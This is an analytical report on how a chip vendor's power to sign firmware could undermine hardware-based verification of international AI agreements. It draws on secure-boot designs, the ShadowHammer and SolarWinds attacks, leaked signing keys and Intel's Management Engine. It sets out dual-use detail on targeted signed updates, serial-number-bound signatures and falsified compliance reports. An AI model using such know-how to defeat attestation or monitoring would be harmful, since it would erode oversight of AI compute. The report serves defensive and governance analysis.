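# Vendor-controlled firmware, microcode and update channels as backdoors in roots of trust

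## What a root of trust is, and why one inspection does not settle what a chip will do

Firmware is software that is stored in or loaded into a hardware component and controls it at a level below the operating system. Processors, AI accelerators, network cards and the small management computers on server boards all run firmware, and the manufacturer commonly keeps the ability to replace it after sale. A root of trust is the component that must behave correctly for all other security checks on a device to be reliable, so a company that can change its firmware can make those checks unreliable. This is an ordinary commercial dependence between a manufacturer and its customers, but it becomes a possible backdoor when two states use the same chips to check whether they are keeping their promises to each other.

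Suppose state A and state B agree to limit how they train large AI models. B's data centre runs on accelerators made by a company in state A. Before the agreement takes effect, engineers from both states strip a random sample of the chips layer by layer, scan the layers with an electron microscope and compare the result with the design files. They also read the firmware, and both sides accept the findings. A year later the company publishes a firmware update which, according to its release notes, closes a security hole. The update carries a valid signature, so B's operators install it, and the chips now run code that no inspector has seen.

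Repeating the microscope work would be expensive and would not help, because the update does not change the circuits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as a way to check untrusted hardware, and notes that it destroys the sampled chips and that a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

B could decline the update, but its chips would then keep any flaws the update would have fixed. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), a proposal for licensing chips through their firmware, points out that attackers can exploit one flawed release indefinitely on any chip that still accepts it. Flaws matter to State A too, because they may let B get around whatever checks the firmware performs. An agreement that froze the firmware on inspection day would therefore prevent either state from having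 its flaws fixed.

### Firmware, fuses, hashes and signatures

In a 2018 notice, the US standards agency NIST described firmware as software that gives low-level control of hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. It added that much firmware is permanently installed and that owners may rarely or never update it. By contrast, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists computing, networking and memory components among the parts of existing AI accelerators that a firmware update could reprogram.

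The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs. The factory fixes it in the silicon, and no ordinary update can replace it. The chip also has fuses, which are memory bits that the factory can set once and nobody can change back. Designers use fuses for information that must survive every update, such as whose signature the chip accepts.

A hash is a short number computed from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file changes the number completely, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same number. To add a digital signature to firmware, the vendor hashes the file and signs the hash with a secret key. The device, which can recognise the matching public key, hashes the firmware again and uses that key to check that the signature fits. A valid signature shows that someone holding the secret key approved exactly this file, but it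 does not show what the file does.

Secure boot is a start-up process that refuses any firmware without a valid signature. Rollback protection is a counter or fuse that stops the device from returning to an older version, because an old version with a known hole still carries a perfectly good signature. In simplified form, a device with both features accepts firmware *F*, which arrives with a public key *pk*, a signature *s* and a version number *v*, when three conditions hold:

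- Hash(*pk*) equals the key hash in the fuses.
- Verify(*pk*, Hash(*F*), *s*) returns "valid".
- *v* is at least the minimum version in the fuses.

None of the three conditions concerns what *F* does, so a sabotaged patch passes on the same terms as a careful one if the same key signed both. In the two-state case, the third condition also prevents B from going back to the firmware that the inspectors read and accepted, because that firmware will no longer start once an update raises the minimum version.

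Two more terms, prover and verifier, come from computer security by way of arms control. The prover is the party that shows it keeps an agreement, and the verifier is the party that checks. Baker and colleagues add that the prover may try to prove its compliance falsely. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements put each state in both roles at once, which affects who has most to fear from the vendor.

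### One start-up, from boot ROM to running system

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes the boot sequence for one version of the chip, Earl Grey. It distinguishes the "Silicon Creator", whose keys go into the chip at manufacture, from the "Silicon Owner", who holds the chip now and may later pass it on. The Silicon Creator is what this report calls the vendor.

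At power-on, the hardware lets the processor execute only the boot ROM. The ROM checks two storage slots for the next stage, ROM_EXT, and picks the copy with the higher security version. That copy's header identifies the vendor key needed to verify it. If the key is not among those the vendor placed in one-time programmable memory at the factory, the boot fails. Otherwise, the ROM hashes the copy and checks the vendor's signature against the hash. If this first check fails, the ROM tries the other slot. If it succeeds, the ROM makes ROM_EXT executable and jumps to it.

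ROM_EXT then performs the second signature check, which works much like the first but verifies the bootloader with the owner's keys. ROM_EXT also prepares the certificates for attestation, a signed report of the device's identity and what it is running. The owner's bootloader then takes over, and the owner can add checks for the kernel and anything above it.

| Stage | Whose signature it needs | What checks the signature | Who can replace it later |
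|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | None | Nothing | Nobody |
| ROM_EXT | The vendor's | Boot ROM, using keys in one-time memory | The vendor |
| Bootloader | The owner's | ROM_EXT, using the owner's keys | The owner |
| Kernel and later code | The owner's | The owner's earlier stages, if the owner extends the chain | The owner |

On a server, the chain continues into the main machine. There, the hardware root of trust typically verifies the BIOS or UEFI image first, according to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*. This image is the firmware that starts the main processor.

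An inspection can come close to settling the first row of the table, the ROM, for good, although OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a way to patch the ROM in the field on some designs, for very rare and critical bugs. It cannot settle the second row, ROM_EXT, because the vendor can replace all but an immutable section of that code by signing a new version. ROM_EXT runs before any of the owner's code, and the owner cannot alter it. The designers present this as a protection, since a new owner has to trust the vendor but none of the previous owners. That is a real improvement for a company buying second-hand equipment, but state B's question is whether it can trust the vendor.

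The vendor can also include all or part of a device's identity number in what it signs, and the signature then works only on matching devices. So a vendor could in principle sign an image that runs on the chips in one data centre but that otherwise identical chips in a foreign laboratory would reject.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, another open-source root of trust, divides the power differently. Its fuses hold a minimum security version and a hash covering the vendor's public keys. At start-up, its ROM checks the vendor's and the owner's signatures on a single header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which contains a hash of each firmware image, so signing the header protects the whole package. The ROM rejects the firmware if either party's signature is wrong or the version is too low. The CHIPS Alliance says the purpose is to let the manufacturer vouch for the firmware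 while the owner ensures that only authorised updates reach the device. In the two-state case, B would then hold a veto over the update. That is worth having, but B would still not know what is inside the compiled code it is asked to approve, and could not run a corrected version that the vendor has declined to sign.

The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a data-centre specification with contributors from Microsoft, Google, Intel and others, also requires every device to have a mechanism that stops older, validly signed firmware from running. In one worked example, the ROM copies the key and the code into internal memory before checking them, and no outside port should be able to reach that memory during the check, so that nobody can swap the code between the check and its use. These measures are good protection against an outsider trying to run unsigned code, but they give no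 protection against the holder of the signing key.

### Two opposite fears

Ordinary computer security mostly assumes that the vendor acts in good faith. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that hardware backdoors need not be a concern in most settings but are highly relevant between states because of what states can do. It lists NVIDIA, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron among the companies that might have introduced a weakness into an AI chip. Baker and colleagues go further and consider a case in which a government organises designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to work together against the verifier. Many of the security experts they interviewed said that this differs from the threats they normally plan for.

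The verifier fears that a chip will falsely report compliance. One proposal that Baker and colleagues examine would have AI chips sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model. Secure boot would guarantee that only approved software writes the certificates. If the prover's government can get different software approved, the certificates will be authentic but false. The prover may also attack the chip without the vendor's help. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that the users of a monitored chip could themselves attack it for economic or military advantage. For instance, a user with physical access can disturb the supply voltage at the right moment, which may make an unprotected chip accept an invalid signature.

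The chip's user has almost the opposite fear, that the chip will obey someone else and might copy out model weights, slow down, or stop. Researchers have openly proposed some of these functions for verification. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would throttle their own performance unless the verifier regularly confirmed compliance, and they warn that this kind of enforcement function raises the risk of adversarial use. According to the firmware-licensing proposal, moving from a simple licence to finer controls on use would take one more firmware update. Defences against tampering can also shut down the hardware or delete its data. Spying is harder to document from this literature, since Baker and colleagues raise espionage and sabotage in connection with separate monitoring devices attached to AI chips. The same worry extends fairly easily to the chip's own firmware, because that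 firmware is closer to the data.

These fears affect the two states unequally, even if both use the same chips and accept the same inspections. In B's data centre, B is the user, and the vendor answers to the government of A, the verifier. If the agreement is reciprocal and A uses the same company's chips at home, B is the verifier there, and the vendor answers to the government of A, now the prover. B therefore has both reasons to worry about the vendor. A's remaining fear is that B will tamper with the chips, and the vendor is A's ally against that.

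### The argument in five premises

In a passage on untrusted hardware designers, Baker and colleagues say that one open problem is how to keep the designer from abusing "their usual authority to sign firmware updates".

1. **Only the vendor can sign.** Firmware runs on the device if the vendor's key has signed it, and the vendor's signature is enough on its own.
2. **The device runs what is signed, at a level that decides or reports the verification result.** The replaceable code either produces the evidence of compliance or controls the component that does.
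3. **The vendor's government can obtain a signature.** It may do so through a legal order, through informal pressure or by stealing the key.
4. **The altered firmware can reach the inspected device.** It may arrive as a routine update that the operator installs, or through some other vendor channel, meaning any path by which the manufacturer can change or command a device after sale.
5. **The other party cannot tell.** Neither the device's own reports nor any outside check reveals the change in time to matter.

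Inspecting a chip therefore does not guarantee how it will behave later. What the inspectors found remains true of the circuits they scanned and the firmware they read, but it applies to the running chip only until someone installs different firmware.

This is a claim about what a vendor and its government could do, and it does not assume that any government has done it or intends to. Every premise is contestable. The first two are engineering questions whose answers can differ between chips, as OpenTitan and Caliptra already show. The third depends mostly on law and the fourth on how a data centre handles its updates. Attestation exists largely to make the fifth false, and a rule that no update is valid without signatures from several treaty parties would make the first false. The argument needs all five premises, so if one fails for a particular chip, the conclusion does not follow for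 that chip.

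## The power to sign an update, and what counts as a backdoor

People often call any unwelcome power over a device a backdoor. That is too loose for the two-state case, because a vendor that can sign firmware may never have done anything wrong with that ability. Four terms keep the possibilities apart:

- A **backdoor** is access to a device that someone created deliberately and did not disclose to the owner.
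- A **vulnerability** is a flaw that nobody intended and that an attacker may be able to use.
- A **latent capability** is a power that its holder may never misuse. The vendor's ability to sign new firmware is one.
- A **kill switch** is a way to disable a device. If the owner does not know about it, it is also a backdoor.

An ordinary security patch is not a backdoor. The vendor announces it, explains what it fixes and sends the same file to every customer. But state B cannot easily tell an ordinary patch from one in which a programmer has planted a flaw that looks like a mistake. The flaw is a backdoor because the programmer intended it, and an inspector cannot determine that intention by reading the code.

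Vendors can have honest reasons to make a patch for one customer, such as a fault that appears only in that customer's configuration. The patch is not a backdoor if the customer knows what it does, but it is one if it also opens access that the vendor has not mentioned. Even an honest one-customer patch removes a protection, because there are no other customers running the same file who might find something wrong with it.

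A disclosed remote-disable feature is a kill switch but not a backdoor, and treaty parties might want one. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to limit abuse of chips that enforce an agreement on their own users. They also describe a milder version in which a few of the prover's own chips issue the licences that its other chips need, while the verifier monitors all communication with the issuing chips. The verifier would then know about every licence but could not withhold one. However, the two states can agree only to the feature as it exists when they sign. If the vendor can later replace the firmware that controls when the switch operates, it can add a second, undisclosed trigger.

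### The steps a hostile update must complete

Someone first has to write the hostile code, which is easiest for the vendor because it has the source code. The code then needs a valid signature. The file has to reach the data centre, and an operator or an automatic updater has to install it. The code also has to survive restarts, when secure boot would reject an unsigned implant but will run a signed one every time. Finally, it has to stay unnoticed for as long as its purpose requires.

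B can defend itself in three obvious ways: keep the machines disconnected from any outside network (an air gap), refuse updates, or rely on rollback protection.

| Step | Air gap | Owner refuses updates | Rollback protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Sign it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Deliver it | Blocks delivery over a network, but not a file that staff carry in | No effect | No effect |
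| Install it | No effect once the file is inside | Blocks it, unless the vendor can install without asking | Blocks only a version number that is too low, and the vendor chooses the number |
| Survive a restart | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stay unnoticed | Cuts the code off from its author | No effect | No effect |

An air gap is most useful against code that has to receive instructions or send out stolen data. It is much weaker against firmware that only misreports what a chip is doing, since such firmware needs no contact with its author. Refusing updates is the strongest of the three defences, but it leaves known flaws open and cannot remove anything already in the firmware at purchase. Rollback protection stops outsiders from installing old releases but does not protect against the vendor.

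### Signing for one serial number

Some chips, such as OpenTitan, let the vendor tie a signature to a particular device. In simplified form, the vendor signs Hash(*d*, *F*) instead of Hash(*F*), where *F* is the firmware and *d* is the target's serial number. Each chip checks the signature by computing the hash with its own serial number. Only the target gets the hash that the vendor signed, so every other chip rejects the file.

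This has ordinary uses, such as giving one customer a debugging version that won't run anywhere else. But it also makes targeting hard to detect, because the vendor can send the special file only to the target, and other customers and outside researchers never receive a copy. If B passes the file to a foreign laboratory, the engineers there will have to study the code without running it normally. B could compare its update's hash with those of the updates other customers received, and a public log of signed versions would make this easier, but a difference would prove only that the file is unusual.

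An attacker can also send everyone the same file and put the list of targets inside it. This is easier to discover, because thousands of people who aren't targets also receive the file. Attackers did this to customers of the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS in 2018.

### Two attacks through trusted updates

ASUS computers came with a program called Live Update, which fetched new software and, according to Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), new BIOS and UEFI firmware. Attackers added a backdoor to copies of the program, and ASUS's update servers distributed those copies with valid ASUS signatures.

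According to Kaspersky, which discovered the attack, the code selected its targets by MAC address, the number that identifies a network adapter. It hashed the machine's MAC addresses and compared the results with a table. If it found a match, it downloaded a second program from the attackers' server. Otherwise it wrote a small file containing dates and did nothing more. Some entries required two matching addresses, because certain virtual adapters have the same address on every machine. Kaspersky collected 230 samples with 14 different tables and recovered more than 600 target addresses. Hashing hid the list poorly, because a MAC address has only 48 bits and a researcher can try the plausible ones until a hash matches. This kind of guessing would not work on a long random serial number.

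The number of machines that received the code is uncertain. Kaspersky found it on the computers of more than 57,000 of its users and says the worldwide total is unknown. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gives an estimate of about 500,000 computers, and INCIBE's *ASUS tool infected by Operation ShadowHammer* gives more than a million users.

Kaspersky connects the attack to the group behind an earlier backdoor called ShadowPad but does not name a government. It does not know how the attackers obtained the signatures, which came from two certificates that had also signed at least 3,000 genuine ASUS files. It thinks the attackers either copied the certificates or took over a machine on ASUS's network that held them.

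The attack ran from at least June to November 2018, according to INCIBE. Kaspersky found it on 29 January 2019, about seven months after it began. There were signs as early as June 2018, when a Reddit user posted a screenshot of a "critical" ASUS update that had no name or version number. Other users sent the updater to a malware-scanning service, but they apparently sent the genuine program and not the file it had delivered. A month after Kaspersky warned ASUS, the company was still signing new software with one of the compromised certificates.

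The attackers in the SolarWinds case worked further inside the vendor, a Texas company whose Orion software manages computer networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, says the federal government identified the attacker as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders were in SolarWinds' network by January 2019. That October they tested whether they could insert code into an Orion release, and in February 2020 they began inserting the SUNBURST backdoor.

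The SolarWinds attackers used a separate tool to add the backdoor while the company's automated system was building the finished program, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. They did not change the stored source code, so a reviewer who read it would have found nothing wrong. A signature on the finished file would have covered the backdoor too.

Customers could download the affected versions from late March to early June 2020. GAO reports that the malicious file stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation and then began collecting information, which some machines sent to the attackers. The attackers then chose which victims to pursue. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. SolarWinds has an interest in a low figure and based its estimate partly on a sample of internet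 address look-ups, but it says estimates by US government entities and other researchers are consistent with its own. A National Security Council official told GAO that the attack compromised nine federal agencies.

The attackers removed SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020. A security firm found the first evidence of the campaign in November, about eight months after the first affected release. According to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*, FireEye alerted SolarWinds on 12 December. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes an earlier customer complaint that may have been related. The company, the customer and two outside security firms investigated it together without finding the backdoor.

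SolarWinds says SUNBURST could not have affected customers who downloaded the update but never installed it, or who installed it only on servers without internet access. This is good evidence for both defences, but the second group did install the malicious code. They were safe because SUNBURST needed to contact the attackers, whereas a firmware change that falsified compliance reports could work without contacting anyone.

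ShadowHammer and SUNBURST were ordinary software running on top of an operating system. They show that people install hostile code if it arrives through the vendor's usual channel, but neither changed the firmware of an AI chip. Firmware would probably be harder to monitor, since most security software runs above it.

### Two leaks of signing keys

In March 2023 an extortion group called Money Message attacked MSI, another Taiwanese hardware maker. Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report* says the group claimed to have 1.5 terabytes of data and demanded $4 million. The group later began publishing the data, which included secret keys for Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking a computer's start-up firmware.

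The factory stores a hash of the manufacturer's public key in fuses, and Boot Guard starts from that hash. The matching secret key signs a file that identifies a second key, and the second key signs a file containing the hash of the first block of firmware. Anyone who holds both secret keys can alter that block and sign it so that the computer accepts it.

Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counts 166 products affected by the leaked Boot Guard keys and 57 affected by a different set of firmware-signing keys. Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* gives an earlier Boot Guard count of 116. Both count product models, and neither source gives the number of machines in use. Binarly, a firmware-security company, says the leak also weakened Boot Guard on some devices from Intel, Lenovo, Supermicro and others. It compared MSI's public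 firmware files with earlier releases and concluded that the intruders had not implanted malicious code.

Detection was quick because the thieves advertised what they had. Binarly's founder confirmed the leaked key on 5 May, about two months after the attack. But Matrosov and Pagani (2025) explain in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that existing devices stay vulnerable years later because the key hash is in the hardware and nobody can change it. They also report that a firmware update package from another manufacturer, Clevo, contained Boot Guard secret keys in 2025.

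PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in 2024, resulted from computer makers mishandling the Platform Key, the master key for UEFI Secure Boot. Whoever holds this key can change the lists of software that a PC accepts or rejects at start-up. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to computer makers, included test keys in its sample code and expected the makers to replace them. Many makers shipped the test keys in their products, even though some had "DO NOT TRUST" written in their certificates.

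Binarly's *PKfail* reports untrusted keys in more than 10 per cent of the firmware files in a collection of tens of thousands. The affected files date from May 2012 to June 2024, cover almost 900 device models and contain 22 different untrusted keys. Someone who Binarly suspects worked for a contract manufacturer put the secret half of one key on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, behind a four-character password. Matrosov and Pagani say that it stayed there from January to June 2023. Binarly noticed it in 2024, when manufacturers had been shipping test keys for about 12 years. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024), a set of conference slides, lists servers, cash machines and voting machines among the affected equipment.

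PKfail is easier to repair than the MSI leak because the Platform Key is stored in rewritable memory. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, recommends installing the vendor's latest firmware and also points to a tool that replaces the test keys. Matrosov and Pagani found almost no vulnerable firmware among 2025 releases. The usual fix for a bad vendor key is thus another vendor update, which is reasonable for most PC owners but awkward for state B.

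By the definitions above, ShadowHammer and SUNBURST were backdoors because the people who inserted them acted deliberately, even though neither vendor knew about them. The MSI leak and PKfail created vulnerabilities that others could have used to install backdoors.

### A stolen key and a key used by its owner

None of these cases shows a vendor knowingly signing hostile code. Intruders compromised ASUS, SolarWinds and MSI, and the companies behind PKfail were careless. The cases are therefore strong evidence of what a trusted signature makes possible, but much weaker evidence of how a vendor would choose to use one.

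A vendor that chose to sign a hostile update would have several advantages over a thief. The ShadowHammer attackers modified an ASUS program from 2015, used a different certificate from the genuine updaters, left out the signing time and sent victims to a web address that ASUS did not control. A vendor could build the hostile version from current source code and sign it in the usual way. The attackers also had to find out their victims' MAC addresses, and Kaspersky does not know how they got them. A chip vendor may already know which serial numbers it sold to which data centre.

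A vendor that had written the hostile code itself, or whose government had ordered it to keep quiet, would also have strong reason not to help investigators. By contrast, ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of its recent updaters within three days of the discovery, and SolarWinds shared the affected code with security researchers. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, which makes tampering harder for an intruder but would not stop the company's own management from adding a backdoor.

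A vendor also faces pressures in the other direction. It has to involve its own engineers, any of whom might talk, and discovery could drive away customers around the world, a risk to its reputation that a thief doesn't face. It may well refuse, as Apple did in 2016 when the US government wanted it to sign special iPhone software.

Even if B found a hostile update, the signature would show only that someone had used the vendor's key, not who was responsible. The vendor could say that the key had been stolen, and leaks such as MSI's make that believable whether or not it is true.

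### How far premises 1 and 4 hold

Premise 1 claims both that only the vendor can sign and that the vendor's signature is enough. The MSI leak and PKfail show that the first claim is false for many computers. This doesn't weaken the argument against the inspected chip, which needs only the second claim. Extra signers add to the danger, and they also endanger state A, because B's operators could use a leaked key to sign firmware that falsifies compliance.

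The second claim holds wherever the device requires only the vendor's signature, but not for a design like Caliptra, which also requires the owner's. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could revoke an untrusted vendor's key and give the verifier the authority to approve firmware. They describe revocation as a common function of cryptographic systems, but Binarly warns that revoking a leaked firmware key can take years or be impossible by design. Whether the idea works for a given chip depends on what the designers put in its fuses, so the parties would have to check before relying on it.

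Premise 4, that altered firmware can reach the device, is true by default for any device that takes updates from its vendor. B can make it false temporarily by refusing every update and closing any channel that installs updates without B's approval. Once B accepts a patch, the premise is true again, even if the device is air-gapped.

B could instead hold each update for a few weeks and see whether other customers report trouble. That would catch clumsy sabotage, but ShadowHammer stayed hidden for about seven months and SUNBURST for about eight, even though both had gone to thousands of machines. Waiting also wouldn't help if the vendor had signed the update only for B's serial numbers, because no other customer would have installed it.

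## Management engines and the dispute over Intel's

A management engine is a separate processor inside a computer's chipset or CPU package that runs vendor-signed code with high privileges. Intel has built one into almost all its chipsets since 2008, and critics have called it a backdoor for about ten years. Servers with AI accelerators also need a main processor, often from Intel or AMD, so state B may have management engines in its data centre whoever makes its accelerators. B can delay updates to the engine but cannot run these servers without it.

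### A second computer in the chipset

*Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022) gives Intel's own description of three generations of the engine. The engine has a 32-bit processor with the architecture of the old Intel 486, up to 1.9 megabytes of its own memory, and an operating system derived from Minix, a small Unix-like system. It sits in the Platform Controller Hub, the chip that links the main processor to external devices. Most Intel computers, including servers, have one.

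The engine's boot ROM holds a hash of Intel's public key and checks Intel's signature before it runs any firmware. Computer makers can sign the BIOS and the firmware of some smaller components, but only Intel can sign the engine's firmware. Intel keeps the private keys in secure hardware at one of its facilities and changes them with each major generation. Unlike Caliptra, the engine does not check for a second signature from the owner, so Intel's signature is enough.

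Hasarfaty (2019), in *Behind The Scenes Of Intel Security And Manageability Engine*, lists three jobs for the engine: starting the computer, running security services and allowing remote management. The engine has to start first because the main processor cores stay in reset until it releases them, according to Platform System Interface's *Intel platforms*, notes from an open-source firmware project. Before releasing them, the engine sets up the clocks and loads firmware into the power-management controller, without which the computer cannot boot.

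The engine also produces some of the evidence that an inspector might want. It can act as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and signs reports on what software a computer has started. On a machine that uses this built-in TPM, the reports come from Intel's firmware. On some servers, according to Intel (2020), the engine also enforces power limits and supplies power readings, which administrators could not trust if an attacker took over the engine. Inspectors who used those readings to estimate how hard a data centre was working would have the same problem.

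Sources disagree about what else the engine can reach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, says the engine has direct access to memory, screen, keyboard and network. Skochinsky and Corna, two independent reverse engineers, give a narrower account in their 2017 talk *Intel ME*. They say the engine can read and write main memory, except for some sensitive areas, but as far as they know it needs help from other firmware or drivers to reach most other hardware. They also say that on boards that supply it with separate power, the engine can keep running while the computer is asleep or off, though it cannot use main memory then.

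The owner controls one limit on the engine, an Intel feature called VT-d that restricts which parts of memory each device can reach. Intel says that a correct VT-d configuration stops even a compromised engine from reading system memory. This would give B some protection that does not depend on the engine's firmware. But B's own software has to configure VT-d, and the engine is already running when that software starts.

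### Active Management Technology

People often confuse the engine with Active Management Technology (AMT), an application that runs on it. AMT lets a company's IT staff turn a computer on, see its screen, control its keyboard and start it from a remote disk, even if the main operating system has crashed. Gehler and colleagues say that Intel does not support AMT on consumer models, Atom computers or servers. On computers that have it, AMT listens for commands only after someone has enabled and configured it. An AI server may therefore have the engine without AMT, and operators usually manage such a server through a baseboard management controller instead.

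Intel originally built the engine to run AMT. Skochinsky and Corna date the first version to 2005. In 2007 Intel began shipping versions without AMT, and over the years it added other functions to the engine, such as controlling fans and acting as a TPM.

Some versions also had an anti-theft feature that could lock a stolen laptop on a command sent over a mobile network. The engine acted on this "poison pill" only if Intel had signed it and the owner had enrolled the laptop and paid for a subscription. Intel closed the service in 2015 and has removed the feature from the firmware. The feature was a disclosed kill switch, not a backdoor, but it shows that a remote command signed by Intel could once disable a customer's computer.

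### AMD's processor and Microsoft's firmware

AMD's counterpart is the Platform Security Processor (PSP), which AMD now calls AMD Secure Technology and has put in virtually all its processors since 2013. In late 2017, makers of AMD motherboards began to offer a BIOS setting to disable it. On the mailing list of coreboot, an open-source replacement for start-up firmware, the engineer Pearson (2017) objected to the word "disable" for either company's product. In his view, owners can limit the PSP and Intel's engine to some extent but can never remove them.

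Newer PCs may also contain Pluton, a security processor whose firmware comes from Microsoft. *Windows 11 Upgrade The Hardware Security Focused Refresh* (2025), by the security firm IOActive, describes versions on AMD, Qualcomm and Intel chips. On Intel chips, the Pluton firmware runs on the Partner Security Engine, which Intel (2026) includes in its current list of security features. Microsoft updates Pluton directly through Windows Update. IOActive counts this as a protection against supply-chain attacks because the patches do not depend on each computer maker. For B, these updates would let a second American company change code beneath the operating system. However, Pluton is a feature of Windows PCs, and IOActive does not describe it in AI servers.

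### A hidden switch for a US government programme

In June 2016, an Intel spokesperson responded to the backdoor charge by saying that Intel did not share the engine's source code but that the engine was "very secure", according to Slashdot's *Is the 'Secret' Chip In Intel CPUs Really That Dangerous?* In May 2017 Intel disclosed a critical flaw in AMT, and EFF published its criticism about a week later.

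EFF complained that every Intel customer had to run secret code that only Intel could sign and that might contain more such flaws. It did not accuse Intel of planting a backdoor. It asked Intel to document the engine's modules, let customers audit them, and either provide an off switch or allow a minimal version of the firmware that outsiders could check.

The engine already had an off switch of sorts, which the Moscow security company Positive Technologies described in August 2017 in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*. Its researchers found a setting with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable" in configuration files from tools that Intel gives to motherboard makers. High Assurance Platform was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for trustworthy computers. When the researchers enabled the setting, the engine reported "Alt Disable Mode" and stopped responding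 to the operating system.

They found that with the bit set, the engine still starts the hardware and Boot Guard. One of its modules then enters a loop instead of launching the remaining programs, and leaves the loop only for power events such as a restart. The firmware also changes a Boot Guard setting in this mode, but the researchers could not determine what it controls. Corna (2018), in *HAP AltMeDisable bit*, still lists the setting's effect as unknown.

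Intel confirmed the connection to the programme. It said it had made the modification at the request of equipment manufacturers, whose customer was evaluating High Assurance Platform, and that the mode had undergone limited testing and was not officially supported. *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* reports that Intel gave The Register the same statement. Intel did not say that the NSA had asked for the switch directly, or explain why the switch was left undocumented.

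### Disabled, or only limited?

In 2016 Nicola Corna, then an engineering student in Milan, and other coreboot users found that they could erase much of the Management Engine's firmware and still use the computer. Corna turned this into a program called me_cleaner, which can remove parts of Intel's signed code but cannot modify the code itself.

As Corna explains in *me_cleaner*, owners of computers from before about 2008 could remove the firmware altogether. Later models switch themselves off after 30 minutes if they find no valid firmware, so me_cleaner keeps the modules that start the hardware. On computers from 2015 onwards, this shrinks the firmware from 2–7 megabytes to about 300 kilobytes. The owner loses AMT, the built-in TPM and some other functions. After the Positive Technologies discovery, Corna added an option to set the HAP bit as well.

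In December 2017 Pearson and another coreboot user, Alberto Bursi, argued over what to call the result. Bursi thought it fair to say "disabled", since an attacker who could exploit what remained could usually take over the computer anyway. Pearson said the engine was "limited but NOT disabled", because its start-up code still ran, that code had contained flaws, and as far as he knew its kernel kept running to handle power events. Corna says that nobody can turn the engine off completely, but that me_cleaner limits its activity to start-up.

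The two men disagreed more about which threat mattered than about the facts. An office worried about a flaw in AMT can reasonably call the engine disabled, but B cannot, because the remaining code is still Intel's and still runs before the main processor. That code also reads the HAP bit and stops if the bit is set. Positive Technologies found no way to exit this mode in the version it studied, but a later version signed by Intel could in principle ignore the bit.

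The firmware is also harder to disable on servers, where Positive Technologies found that removing code without setting the bit does not disable it. The bit seems to still be present on newer machines, since GitHub hosts a modified me_cleaner, updated in March 2026, whose developer claims to support it on Intel's 8th to 14th generation processors.

### What the flaws showed

According to Skochinsky and Corna, researchers first demonstrated hidden code in the engine in 2009. The researchers used a BIOS bug to insert the code into the engine's memory, and had to reinsert it after every restart because the boot ROM rejects altered firmware.

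Intel has since had to deal with three more serious sets of flaws.

**SA-00075 (May 2017).** This flaw let an attacker get past AMT's password check. Intel (2017) rated it critical and listed affected firmware versions going back to 6.x. On machines where AMT was set up, EFF says, a stranger on the network could then do what the IT department could do, such as watch the screen or install a new operating system. The flaw did not let the attacker run their own code inside the engine, but it showed that the engine's documented remote features are enough to take over a computer once the password check fails. In January 2022, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, according to NIST.

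**SA-00086 (November 2017).** Intel (2017) reviewed the engine's security after outside researchers reported problems, and found flaws in the PC, server and mobile versions. Trend Micro's *Intel ME, SPS, and TXE Patched After Discovery of Vulnerabilities* says that an attacker could run code unseen by the user or operating system. These flaws went further than the AMT flaw because the attacker's code could run inside the engine. They also supported Pearson's side of the argument about me_cleaner, since the vulnerable code was in modules needed for start-up and neither removing modules nor setting the HAP bit protected a computer.

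In 2020, Positive Technologies reported a flaw in the engine's boot ROM that leaves the engine's memory unprotected early in start-up. The Register (2020) noted that exploiting it required local and perhaps physical access, and that nobody could patch the ROM in chips already sold. Intel released firmware that blocks the known routes to the flaw and corrected the hardware in later platforms, including several for servers. According to Intel, a successful attacker might load their own engine firmware and obtain the keys that a computer uses to prove its identity. Attestation on these machines is therefore only as sound as the engine's ROM, which is the part that an inspection could verify most conclusively.

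The first two sets of flaws mainly endanger the computer's owner. The boot ROM flaw also endangers the verifier, because B's operators have physical access to their own servers and could use stolen keys to produce false reports.

### Work on the engine's keys in 2025 and 2026

Each engine stores secret root keys in its fuses, encrypted with another key. In March 2025, Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* reported that the company's researchers had extracted this encryption key from two families of low-power Intel processors, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. All chips in a family share the same encryption key, so extracting it from one chip reveals it for the whole family. The researchers say the weakness is in the hardware and that firmware cannot fix it.

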